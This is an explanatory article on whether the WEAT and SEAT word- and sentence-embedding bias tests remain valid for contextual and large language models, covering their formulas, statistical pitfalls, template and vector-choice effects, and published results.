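# Whether word-embedding bias tests such as WEAT and SEAT carry over to contextual and large language models

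## How the Word Embedding Association Test works and what it assumes

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a statistical test for social bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. It compares how close the words for two groups, such as men's and women's names, are to the words for two concepts, such as career and family. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Bath published the test in 2017, and it soon became the most common way to measure bias in language technology. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) counted 34 papers since January 2020, at computational linguistics and fairness conferences alone, that used either WEAT or SEAT, its version for whole sentences.

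WEAT was designed for embeddings that give each word a single fixed vector. Language models since 2018 give a word a different vector in each sentence, and most people now encounter these models only through the text they produce. Researchers therefore disagree about whether WEAT and the tests derived from it still measure anything in these models. Much of the disagreement concerns WEAT's original assumptions, some of which were doubtful even for fixed vectors.

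### Word vectors, old and new

An embedding is a vector (an ordered list of numbers), usually with a few hundred entries. Static embeddings give each word one vector, which stays the same in every sentence. The best-known static embeddings, word2vec and GloVe, date from 2013 and 2014. Both learn from which words occur near each other in a large body of text (a corpus), so words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors.

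Each word has one vector, so all senses of the word share it. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) had this problem with first names such as "Will", which is also a verb, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the paper that introduced WEAT. They measured how far each name's vector lay from the centre of all the name vectors and removed the 20% that were least name-like.

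A contextual embedding is the vector that a language model computes for a word in a particular sentence, so "bank" gets different vectors in a sentence about a river and a sentence about a loan. ELMo and BERT, two models from 2018, made such vectors standard. A sentence encoder turns a whole sentence into one vector, for instance by averaging the vectors of its words. A generative model, such as GPT-2 or a present-day chatbot, produces text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). It computes contextual embeddings in the process, but its users see only the text.

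WEAT compares vectors by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The numerator of the cosine is the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, so the cosine depends only on their directions. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

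### The human test behind WEAT

WEAT is modeled on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task that the psychologists Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998. Words appear one at a time on a screen, and the participant sorts each by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share one key, while insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, insects share a key with pleasant words. Most people sort faster when flowers and pleasant words share a key, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of the strength of the association. They usually report it as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

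Psychologists dispute what the IAT measures. Some critics think that response times reflect how familiar or eye-catching the categories are. Others object that participants can know a stereotype from their culture without sharing it. A person's score also varies between sittings, with a rather weak test-retest reliability of about 0.60. A 2009 meta-analysis led by Greenwald concluded that IAT scores predict behaviour independently of what people report about themselves, but a later one led by Frederick Oswald found that they predict it only weakly, and no better than explicit questions do. So when WEAT agrees with the IAT, it agrees with a contested test. The objection about cultural knowledge probably applies less to WEAT, since a corpus has no private attitudes that could differ from those of the culture that produced it.

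### The formulas

WEAT needs four lists of words. X and Y are two equally long lists of target words, the words for the groups or concepts under comparison, such as flowers and insects. A and B are two lists of attribute words, the words for the qualities, such as pleasant and unpleasant. Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

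A positive score means that w lies closer, on average, to the words in A. The test statistic compares the two target sets:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

The p-value comes from a permutation test. Pool all the target words, split the pool into two equal halves in every possible way, and compute S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits whose S is greater than the S of the real division. A low value means that the line between flowers and insects sorts the scores better than nearly any arbitrary line through the same words. The effect size is

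d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y

and it cannot exceed 2 in either direction, because the gap between the means of two equal groups is never more than twice the (population) standard deviation of the whole.

This d looks like the IAT's d, but the "subjects" here are words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compare the test to measuring the average association across everyone who wrote the corpus, without being able to observe how those people differ. They therefore warn against comparing the two d values directly. Psychology's labels "small" and "large" have no clear meaning for a WEAT score.

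A small example with invented numbers shows what the formulas respond to. Let two flower words have association scores of 0.10 and 0.06, and two insect words −0.02 and 0.02. The means are 0.08 and 0.00, so they differ by 0.08. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.045, and d is about 1.8, close to the maximum. (This is the population standard deviation. With the sample version, which divides by three instead of four, d falls to about 1.55, so two programs can give different effect sizes for the same data.)

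Four words allow only six equal splits, with S values of 0.16, 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.16. The real division has the highest, 0.16. The published formula counts only splits with a higher S, so p is exactly 0. The more usual convention also counts ties, including the real division itself, so p is one in six, or about 0.17. Neither value is strong evidence, because six splits are too few to produce a meaningfully small p-value. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 splits, and two sets of 25 allow more than a hundred trillion. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) treats the p-value as a measure of separation, in which 0 means that the target sets separate perfectly along the stereotype and 0.5 means that they do not separate at all. That interpretation suits the four-word example better than statistical significance does.

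Dividing all four scores by 100 shrinks the difference in means from 0.08 to 0.0008 and the standard deviation by the same factor, so d is still about 1.8 and the p-value does not change. The effect size therefore measures how far apart the two target sets' mean scores are relative to the spread of the scores, not how large the associations are.

### What the 2017 study found

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) established the test and applied it to a ready-made GloVe embedding. The embedding was built from 840 billion tokens of web text and had 2.2 million entries of 300 numbers each. Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from earlier studies of people, mostly IATs, so they had little room to pick words that would give the result they wanted.

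The first WEAT test compared flowers and insects, a pair Greenwald and colleagues had used to validate the IAT because nearly everyone finds flowers more pleasant and the association is uncontroversial. It serves as a control, since a method that misses this association can't be trusted to measure bias about race or gender. With 25 words in each list, the embedding's effect size was d = 1.50, compared with 1.35 for the IAT's 32 participants. All ten WEAT tests showed associations in the expected direction.

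| Target words | Attribute words | Target words per set | d in the IAT | d in WEAT | p in WEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
| The same groups, names from a hiring study | Pleasant, unpleasant | 16 | none | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ |
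| The same groups, names from a hiring study | Pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | 16 | none | 1.28 | 10⁻³ |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 8 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 10⁻² |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 6 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 10⁻² |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 1.42 | 1.21 | 10⁻² |

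In the hiring study, a field experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. European American names brought 50% more invitations to interview. Caliskan and colleagues showed that the embedding associates the same names with pleasantness to different degrees. This is consistent with the hiring result, though pleasantness is only a proxy for an employer's decision.

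A variant of the test scores one word at a time and compares the scores with facts about the world. For 50 occupations, the closeness of each occupation's name to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its workers in the United States who were women in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with census figures was 0.84. These correlations mean that the measure cannot distinguish prejudice from an accurate statistic. When Caliskan-Islam and colleagues repeated their tests with word2vec vectors from Google News instead of GloVe, every effect was again large and significant, and the two embeddings' gender scores for occupations correlated at 0.88.

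A weakness of the design is that every test in the table was for an association that earlier research gave reason to expect, and none was for an association that people lack. The study is therefore good evidence that WEAT can detect a real bias, but much weaker evidence about how often it would report a bias that doesn't exist.

### Doubts about WEAT on static vectors

Word choice is the most obvious problem. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on bias measurement and found that seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias-measurement work. They then measured how close several published lists of female words were to a vector for unpleasantness, in embeddings of romance reviews and in embeddings of history and biography reviews. The lists gave similar results for romance but widely varying results for history and biography,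 so a scholar asking which genre portrays women more negatively could get different answers from different lists.

Some lists also include words they should exclude. The 2017 list of "unpleasant" words includes "cancer", which in some corpora may occur more often near words for one group for reasons unrelated to dislike. Two published lists of Black and white surnames both contain "Harris" and "Robinson", and the lists were hardly distinguishable in the embedding. Antoniak and Mimno note that a permutation test does not protect against such problems, because it only reshuffles the words already chosen. For example, *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used a larger set of names and found that male and female names separated much less than previous results had suggested.

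A subtler problem is that word frequency can distort the scores. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) used WEAT's association formula and its male and female word lists to give every word in an embedding of English Wikipedia a gender score. Frequent words tended to score as male. To check whether this reflected Wikipedia's content, they shuffled all the words of the corpus at random, five times, and trained new embeddings on the result. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but destroys every association. Average male bias still grew with frequency, with large effects for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. The bias in the shuffled text must therefore come from something other than word associations, and the likely source is that "he" occurs 11.8 million times in the corpus and "she" 3.5 million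 times.

*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) adds that changing only how often "he" occurs can reverse the order in which GloVe ranks words by gender. Valentini and colleagues prefer a measure that uses no vectors and instead counts how often a word appears near female words and near male words. It showed no clear dependence on frequency, but it cannot detect that two words are synonyms unless they occur together. Because WEAT subtracts one target set's scores from the other's, some of the distortion should cancel when the two sets contain equally common words, but the names of a majority and a minority group are seldom equally common.

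van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, show how far this can mislead. They used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas, adapted a word2vec model to each area and ran the WEAT for Black and white names on each. Areas with higher scores also had higher average IAT scores (a correlation of 0.23), and the link held up against controls for poverty, population, education and region. Then they controlled for how often Black names occurred in the tweets relative to white names. The coefficient fell to 0.06, and none of the five measures of racial animus in the study kept a significant relation to WEAT. Three of the five had pointed the wrong way to begin with: where survey respondents expressed more racial resentment, for example, WEAT found less bias. In these data the test was mostly a roundabout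 count of rare names.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, give a mathematical reason for the trouble with frequency. Static methods such as word2vec's skip-gram and GloVe in effect compress a large table of how often words occur together. The inner product of two vectors approximates an entry in that table. If a word w relates equally to "man" and "woman" in the corpus, its inner products with the two vectors are equal. WEAT, however, uses cosines, which divide each inner product by the length of the attribute word's vector, and that length depends on how frequent the word is. For an attribute pair x and y, the neutral word's association score works out as

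s(w) = cos(w, x) × (1 − |x| / |y|)

which is zero only if the two vectors are equally long (or w has no similarity to either). If w has a cosine of 0.30 with x, and x is 10% longer than y, a perfectly neutral word scores −0.03. "Man" and "woman" are about equally common in most corpora, so the flaw often goes unnoticed there. Nothing guarantees the same balance for "pleasant" and "unpleasant" words.

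Their other argument concerns very short word lists. With one word in each target set, the effect size d is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues use this to make "door" more male than "curtain" with the attributes "masculine" and "feminine", but more female with "woman" and "man". For "dog" and "cat", a test statistic of 0.001 gave an effect size of 2. They call the reversals highly significant, at p = 0, but two target words allow only two splits, so the published formula can return only 0 or 0.5.

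They conclude from this that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. The proofs seem to support a slightly weaker claim, because a difference in frequency can push a score against a stereotype as easily as towards it, and the 2017 tests used between six and 32 words per set rather than one. With longer lists, as in the worked example, d can still be large when the associations behind it are negligible.

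Their replacement, the relational inner product association (RIPA), starts from pairs such as "man" and "woman". It takes the difference between the two vectors in each pair, finds the main direction that these differences share and scales it to length 1. A word's score is its inner product with the resulting vector. For a single pair (x, y), and for vectors that reproduce the co-occurrence table perfectly, the score of a word w is proportional to the logarithm of p(w | x) / p(w | y), which compares how likely w is to appear near x and near y. This makes it possible to compare the embedding with its corpus. For 200 neutral words, the average strength of the gender association was almost the same in the corpus (0.125) and the embedding (0.119). For 68 stereotyped words it rose from 0.253 in the corpus to 0.450 in the embedding, and the score for "nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047. So skip-gram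 amplifies some stereotypes, and the bias that WEAT picks up is not entirely an artefact. However, RIPA needs natural word pairs, and its justification assumes a single co-occurrence table behind the vectors, which a model that computes new vectors for each sentence does not obviously have.

### Indicator or predictor

How much these faults matter depends on how WEAT is used. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that WEAT began as an indicator of bias, used to show that embeddings reproduce IAT results, and that researchers later turned it into a predictor "via a somewhat muddy logical journey". Using it as an indicator requires only evidence that a particular embedding links certain names with unpleasant words more than chance would explain, while using it as a predictor requires evidence for a comparison or forecast, such as that a model with d = 0.4 will treat people more fairly than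 one with d = 1.2.

The associations that WEAT measures can cause harm directly when a program bases its decisions on the same cosines. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues imagine a crude program that rates film reviews by adding up how close each word lies to positive and negative words. It would rate a review that mentions an actor with a European American name higher than the same review with an African American name. Most applications put further training between the vectors and the decision, so whether WEAT scores predict bias in them has to be tested by experiment.

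In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, which introduced SEAT, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) stress that WEAT can detect the presence of bias but not its absence. A score near zero may mean that the model is fair, or that the word lists contained the wrong words.

Psychologists check a test's reliability and predictive validity before they use its scores to compare or forecast. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) distinguishes agreement between occasions (such as training the embedding again with a different random seed), between scoring formulas, and between the individual words on a list. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts the behaviour it is supposed to reflect. A test can be reliable without having predictive validity. For example, a WEAT that actually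 counted rare names could return the same score every time.

Even on static vectors, reliability varied between tests. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes word2vec models that performed almost identically on word analogies, getting 76.2% to 76.7% correct. Their gender associations were strong and consistent, but on the three race tests, statistical significance often depended on the random seed.

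### What a transfer to newer models has to assume

Applying WEAT's formula to a contextual or generative model relies on six assumptions. Static vectors satisfy some of them by construction and others only in part.

- A word has one vector. With a static table the researcher looks it up. A contextual model offers as many vectors as there are sentences, and somebody has to choose among them or combine them.
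- Each list of words forms a coherent concept for the model. *Argument from Old Man's View* (2020) notes that WEAT expects its lists to represent the social groups they stand for, and that lists of names can fail to do so.
- The context is neutral. WEAT had no context to worry about. A test on sentences needs a frame around each word, usually a bleached template such as "This is ___", and the frame must add almost nothing of its own.
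- Cosine similarity measures association. Frequency already distorts it in static embeddings, and whether it measures association in contextual models at all is a separate question.
- The scores are repeatable. They should stay roughly the same when a researcher retrains the model, swaps in equivalent words, rewords the template or uses another reasonable formula.
- The score has a link to behaviour. Without one, a WEAT result describes the geometry of some vectors and gives no grounds for expecting the system to treat anyone better or worse.

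## SEAT, the same test applied to whole sentences

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) applies WEAT's formulas to sentence vectors instead of word vectors. May and colleagues introduced it in 2019, a few months after BERT appeared, to test whether sentence encoders had the same biases as GloVe and word2vec. WEAT is the special case in which every sentence is one word long.

### Templates, pooling and p-values

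May and colleagues turned the word lists into sentences by putting each word into several bleached templates, which carry little meaning of their own, such as "This is ___", "___ is here" and "___ are things". The templates rely on pointing words like "this" and "there". Natural sentences would have brought in the word's usual contexts from the training text, and they wanted to measure the encoder's associations with the word itself. A first name goes into eight templates, so a list of 32 names becomes 256 sentences. A noun like "caress" goes into fourteen, because it also has a plural.

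The formulas need one vector per sentence. Some encoders output one per token, and the researcher then has to pool them into one. May and colleagues followed each encoder's usual practice, so the method differs between models:

- The baseline averages the GloVe vectors of the words in the sentence. It has no notion of context at all.
- InferSent and GenSen are recurrent networks, trained partly on judging whether one sentence follows from another. For InferSent they took the highest value in each position of the vectors, and for GenSen the last vector.
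- The Universal Sentence Encoder produces a single vector by itself.
- For ELMo they averaged over the tokens and added up the layers.
- For GPT, the 2018 forerunner of GPT-2, they took the vector of the last token.
- For BERT they took the vector of a special marker that precedes every sentence.

They computed p-values by checking every split of the target sentences into two equal groups when there were at most 100,000 such splits. Otherwise, they sampled 99,999 splits and added one that they counted as at least as extreme as the observed result, so the smallest possible p-value from sampling is 10⁻⁵.

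With so many tests, some will look significant by chance, so they also applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction. It sorts all n p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.01/n, the second with 0.01/(n − 1) and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. *sent bias*, the code that May, Wang and colleagues released, lists 46 tests for GPT. If each of the seven encoders had 46 tests, the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.00003. The actual threshold was lower because the correction also covered variants of the encoders.

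### The biases tested

Most of the 46 tests are word and sentence versions of the ten tests from 2017. Sentences can also include group labels that have no common one-word form, such as "African American". May and colleagues therefore built alternative versions of five tests, replacing names with group terms or group terms with names. Tests with names produced significant results more often than tests with group terms.

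SEAT also covers two stereotypes that are hard to test with single words. The "angry black woman" test compares first names common among white and Black women with adjectives such as "loud" and "hostile" and their opposites. The first author chose the opposites using an online thesaurus, so these lists are less well established than the IAT lists.

The other addition concerns a double bind that Madeline Heilman and colleagues found in a 2004 experiment. People rated women who clearly succeeded in a typically male job as less likable and more hostile than equally successful men, and rated women whose success was unclear as less competent. The SEAT test for likability puts men's and women's names into "___ is an engineer with superior technical skills", and the test for competence puts them into "___ is an engineer". Both put the attribute words into "The engineer is ___". These templates are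 unbleached because the stereotype is about women in a particular situation. Versions with isolated words and with bleached templates serve as controls to check whether an association depends on the engineering context.

### What the encoders scored

The table gives effect sizes for the sentence versions. It leaves out ELMo, because Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, traced ELMo's scores to a coding error that made the model read each sentence letter by letter. One asterisk marks p below 0.01, and two mark results that also remained significant after the correction.

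| Test | Averaged GloVe | InferSent | GenSen | Universal Sentence Encoder | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasantness | 1.56** | 1.65** | 1.22** | 1.38** | 0.81** | 0.62** |
| European/African American names, pleasantness | 0.52** | 1.07** | 0.97** | 0.32* | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male/female names, career/family | 1.74** | 1.69** | 1.63** | 0.83** | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Angry black woman | 0.62** | 0.98** | 1.05** | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
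| Double bind, competence (bleached) | 0.79** | 0.57* | 0.83** | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Double bind, competence (unbleached) | 0.84 | 1.42* | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.17* |
| Double bind, likability (bleached) | 0.69* | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.32 | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| Double bind, likability (unbleached) | 0.51 | 1.33* | 0.05 | 0.48 | −0.87 | 0.99 |

Measured bias nearly disappears in the newer models. The career/family score drops from 1.74 for averaged GloVe vectors to 0.08 for BERT, and the score for European and African American names drops from 0.52 to 0.05. But BERT's score on the harmless control test, flowers and insects, is also less than half of GloVe's, and on isolated words it is only 0.22, which is not significant. So the low scores for race and gender may mean only that the test works badly on BERT.

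Sentence versions of the tests were significant more often than word versions, although the word versions tended to have larger effect sizes. The number of sentences probably accounts for much of this. In the angry black woman test on averaged GloVe vectors, the effect size falls from 1.10 for words to 0.62 for sentences, yet only the sentence result remains significant after the correction. The p-values for sentences are too small because the permutation test treats sentences about the same name, such as "This is Aisha" and "Aisha is here", as separate pieces of evidence.

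Short lists have the reverse problem. Two sets of eight allow only 12,870 splits, so no p-value can be lower than about 0.00008, which is above the strictest thresholds of the correction. A result with that p-value could remain significant only if hundreds of others had smaller ones, and most of the p-values were much larger. The unbleached competence test has eight sentences per group, so BERT's score of 1.17 had practically no chance of remaining significant. May and colleagues report that, after the correction, they found evidence of the double bind only in the bleached controls, and they conclude that the encoders link women with incompetence regardless of context. This pattern seems to result mostly from the number of sentences, and it is weak evidence that context makes no difference.

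The averaged GloVe vectors also help test how the templates affect scores. For isolated words, they reproduce the 2017 effect sizes exactly on the first three tests in the table. This encoder gives "Adam" the same vector in every sentence, so any change at the sentence level must come from the other words in the template or from plural forms of the attribute words. The effect size hardly changes for flowers and insects, but it drops from 1.41 to 0.52 for European and African American names. Template words add variation unrelated to the names, and that variation goes into the denominator of d. A template can therefore cut a score by more than half even in a model that only averages word vectors.

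### Results that do not fit together

Two of the 2017 tests, mathematics/arts and science/arts with male and female terms, are nearly the same. Their lists are equally long, and both are about the same stereotype, so they should give similar results. They do for averaged GloVe vectors, with p-values of 10⁻⁵ on both sentence versions. Three other encoders gave very different p-values:

| Encoder | Mathematics/arts | Science/arts |
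|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10⁻⁵ | 0.14 |
| GenSen | 0.12 | 10⁻³ |
| GPT | 0.89 | 10⁻⁴ |

BERT shows the association only for mathematics, while GenSen and GPT show it only for science. A model could in principle have one association and lack the other, but that is hard to believe here because the models differ in which one they show.

The other anomaly should no longer count as evidence, because the coding error invalidated the ELMo figures behind it. It concerns Tests 3, 4 and 5 in the 2017 list, which compare European and African American names on pleasantness. The word sets shrink from Test 3 to Test 5, and smaller sets make a test less powerful, so p should rise. It does for averaged GloVe vectors (10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² on sentences), but the reported p for ELMo fell from 1 to 0.97 to 10⁻⁴. May and colleagues considered this the more counterintuitive of the two results. The mathematics and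 science results do not involve ELMo and still stand.

Later work found similar patterns in models that the error did not affect. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, ran SEAT on a smaller version of BERT and got −0.12 for mathematics and 0.78 for science. Only the science score was significant, the opposite of what May and colleagues found for the larger BERT. RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, scored −0.11, −0.32 and 0.78 on Tests 3, 4 and 5. As with ELMo, only Test 5, the smallest, was significant, but no known bug explains the RoBERTa result.

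Perhaps their most informative results compare names with group terms. When first names represented men and women, the smaller BERT scored 0.93 on career/family, 0.94 on mathematics/arts and 0.86 on science/arts, all significant. With gendered terms, it scored 0.09, −0.12 and 0.78, although both lists are supposed to represent the same two groups. A researcher using only one list would therefore report gender bias on all three tests with names, but only on science/arts with terms.

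May and colleagues inferred from anomalies in their results that the sentences in each set do not form a coherent concept for these encoders. If an encoder represents the members of a set very differently from one another, their average describes only those particular words and templates, and there is no reason to expect the same result from other names or other pleasant words.

### Templates or cosine

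May and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this sensitivity. First, the templates may carry more meaning than they appear to. Small differences in how common they are, and in how they interact with the inserted words, could separate the members of a set. Second, cosine similarity may be a poor measure of similarity for sentence encoders.

Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested the first explanation on gender and occupations in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*. They drew 20 random subsets of ten occupations from each of two lists, one stereotypically female and one stereotypically male, and scored the subsets with SEAT, one template at a time. If the templates add nothing, they should rank the subsets in about the same order. With the vector of BERT's start marker, which May and colleagues had used, the correlations between bleached templates were very weak and sometimes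 negative. Even the scores from "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which use the same words, were slightly negatively correlated.

Random subsets of one list probably don't differ much in bias, and that alone would lower the correlations. But it cannot be the whole reason, because the results were more stable when Delobelle and colleagues repeated the comparison using the inserted word's vector instead of the start marker's.

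They also compared the words that BERT predicts for the blank in each template, using relative entropy, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. Compared with "This is the ___", the other seven SEAT templates scored between 0.56 and 2.35 over the whole vocabulary, and two unbleached sentences about an engineer and a nurse scored 4.70 and 5.02. For gendered words alone, the seven templates scored only 0.05 to 0.22. So the bleached templates carry less information than ordinary sentences, and very little of it is about gender. The weak correlations probably have more to do with the start marker's vector, which represents the whole sentence, than with any hidden gender content in "this is".

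Templates also cause problems outside SEAT. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) reports an example from one of its tasks, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Rewriting a template from the active to the passive voice moved the difference between women and men in the share of "neutral" answers from −0.114 to 0.175, reversing the direction of the bias.

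The argument for the cosine explanation was that it could also account for odd results on isolated words, which have no sentence template. However, the word-level anomaly that May and colleagues describe is ELMo's, so the coding error removes most of their evidence for this explanation. Other odd word-level results remain. For example, the Universal Sentence Encoder scored 0.02 on the career/family test with isolated names and 0.83 with sentences. Cosine similarity could be the cause, but so could the input, since an isolated name is unusual for a model trained on sentences. We can't tell which from SEAT's results alone. Anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions, is a stronger reason to distrust cosine similarity, but measuring it requires other experiments.

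### Presence, absence and what a positive result proves

May and colleagues caution that WEAT can detect the presence of bias but not its absence, and the same applies to SEAT. *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) shows that the effect size, d, can be 0 even when individual words have strong associations. Suppose two science words have association scores of 0.30 and 0.10, where a positive score means a stronger association with male terms than with female terms, and two arts words have the same two scores. The two means are equal, so d is 0, although all four words are more strongly associated with male terms. This happens because the test compares the two target sets, so a bias they share cancels out. If all four words had exactly the same score, the standard deviation would be 0 and d would be undefined.

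GPT-2 looks nearly unbiased on SEAT's gender tests but not on StereoSet, a collection of sentences with a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical completion. Meade and colleagues found no significant result for GPT-2 on any of six SEAT gender tests, and its average absolute effect size was 0.11, compared with 0.62 for BERT. On StereoSet, GPT-2 preferred the stereotypical completion in 62.65% of the gender examples and BERT in 60.28%, where a model without a preference would score 50%. Delobelle and colleagues point to known flaws in StereoSet's sentences, so the small difference between the two models means little. Meade and colleagues take the mismatch between GPT-2's SEAT and StereoSet results as a reason to doubt SEAT's reliability as a benchmark.

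Researchers who try to remove bias from models still treat a SEAT score near zero as success. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) calls the effect size "the amount of bias". *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that a new method lowers BERT's average gender score from 0.621 to 0.183, and it counts values closer to 0 as lower bias. In the paper's results table, Self-Debias has the same scores as untreated BERT, 0.621 for gender and 0.716 for race, because it changes which words the model produces but not the internal vectors that SEAT measures. Meade and colleagues had left Self-Debias out of their SEAT comparison for this reason, but on StereoSet they found it the strongest of the five methods they tried for reducing racial bias in BERT. A model can therefore become less biased without a change in its SEAT score, or still be biased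 when its score is low.

The assumption that SEAT can detect the presence of bias deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, simulated data without any bias and found that WEAT-style calculations often gave results similar to those published as evidence of bias. They attribute this to averaging a word's similarities and treating the average as a single exact observation, which hides how much the similarities vary. They also object that many studies have no control list of neutral words. Their work concerns static embeddings, but SEAT averages in the same way and also counts one name several times.

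Incoherent sets weaken a positive result in another way. If the sentences with African American names lie closer to the unpleasant sentences than those with European American names do, a permutation test with a sound p-value can show that the two sets differ, but not that race is the reason. The names may also differ in rarity, which explained most of the apparent racial bias in the American tweets that van Loon and colleagues studied. For static embeddings, results agreed across different word lists, two embeddings and census figures, which made such explanations somewhat less likely. But for BERT, the results for names and for group terms do not agree.

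A significant SEAT score is thus good evidence of bias only to the extent that it holds up with other words for the same group, with other templates and against a neutral control list. May and colleagues come close to saying this when they warn that the biases they found may not extend beyond the words and sentences they tested.

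## Which vector stands for a word when every context gives a different one

SEAT compares vectors for whole sentences, although it is meant to test associations between words, such as whether one name lies closer to "pleasant" than another. To apply WEAT's formula to the words themselves, researchers have to choose among the many vectors a contextual model gives each word, or combine them. Some have kept SEAT's templates and used the vector of the inserted word. Others have sampled a word's vectors at random from ordinary text, or averaged many of them.

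### The inserted word's own vector

In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) kept SEAT's templates, formulas and permutation test and changed only the vector. For "This is Shanice", they used the model's vector for "Shanice" instead of its vector for the sentence. They argued that a sentence vector mixes in the effects of the other words, which can hide a bias.

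Language models split rare words into pieces and compute a vector for each piece, so researchers still have to choose which vector to use. Tan and Celis used the first piece's vector. This is reasonable for BERT, where every vector draws on the whole sentence. But GPT and GPT-2 process text from left to right, so the vector for the first piece of a rare name contains no information about the rest of the name, and the test may be comparing fragments of names.

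Tan and Celis ran 92 tests on each contextual model and 60 on GloVe, which has no contextual vectors. The share of tests with a significant positive effect (p below 0.01) was 58% for GloVe, 48% for the smaller BERT, 33% for the larger BERT, 35% for GPT, 32% and 23% for two sizes of GPT-2, and 8% for ELMo. The ELMo figure is doubtful because they built on May and colleagues' code and so probably inherited the coding error behind the earlier ELMo scores.

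These shares pool results for isolated words, whole sentences and words in sentences, so they do not show which vector gives more significant results. The paper's other counts allow that comparison. Each of the six contextual models had 32 tests with the sentence vector and 32 with the word's own vector, or 192 of each kind. The word's own vector gave a significant result in 69 (36%) and the sentence vector in 59 (31%), but only 35 were significant with both. If the two kinds of result were unrelated, about 21 would have coincided, so the agreement is real but weak.

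In the examples below, an asterisk marks p below 0.01.

| Model | Test | Sentence vector | Word's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (smaller) | Male/female names, career/family | −0.74 | 0.67* |
| GPT-2 (larger) | Science/arts, male/female terms | −0.15 | 0.67* |
| BERT (smaller) | Male/female names, pleasantness | 0.68* | −0.44 |
| BERT (larger) | European/African American names from the hiring study, pleasantness | 1.28* | −0.03 |
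| GPT | Male/female names, occupations | 1.74* | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 (smaller) | Double bind, competence (unbleached) | 1.26* | −0.72 |

The word's own vector often scores lower than the sentence vector, and some of the largest effects appear only with sentence vectors, so sentence vectors don't merely hide biases. Tan and Celis recommend using both. That catches more biases, but it also gives each model two chances to be flagged as biased, and the study doesn't show which vector is right when they disagree. The flowers and insects control helps a little. With the word's own vector, it scores 1.00 for the smaller BERT and 0.96 for GPT, but −0.11 and 0.05 for the two GPT-2 models, so a low bias score for GPT-2 with that vector is little evidence that the model is unbiased.

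Tan and Celis also report that none of the negative effects were significant, including some as large as −1.39. This is because the permutation test is one-sided. It gives a strongly negative effect a p-value near 1, so it could not have detected an association that runs against the stereotype.

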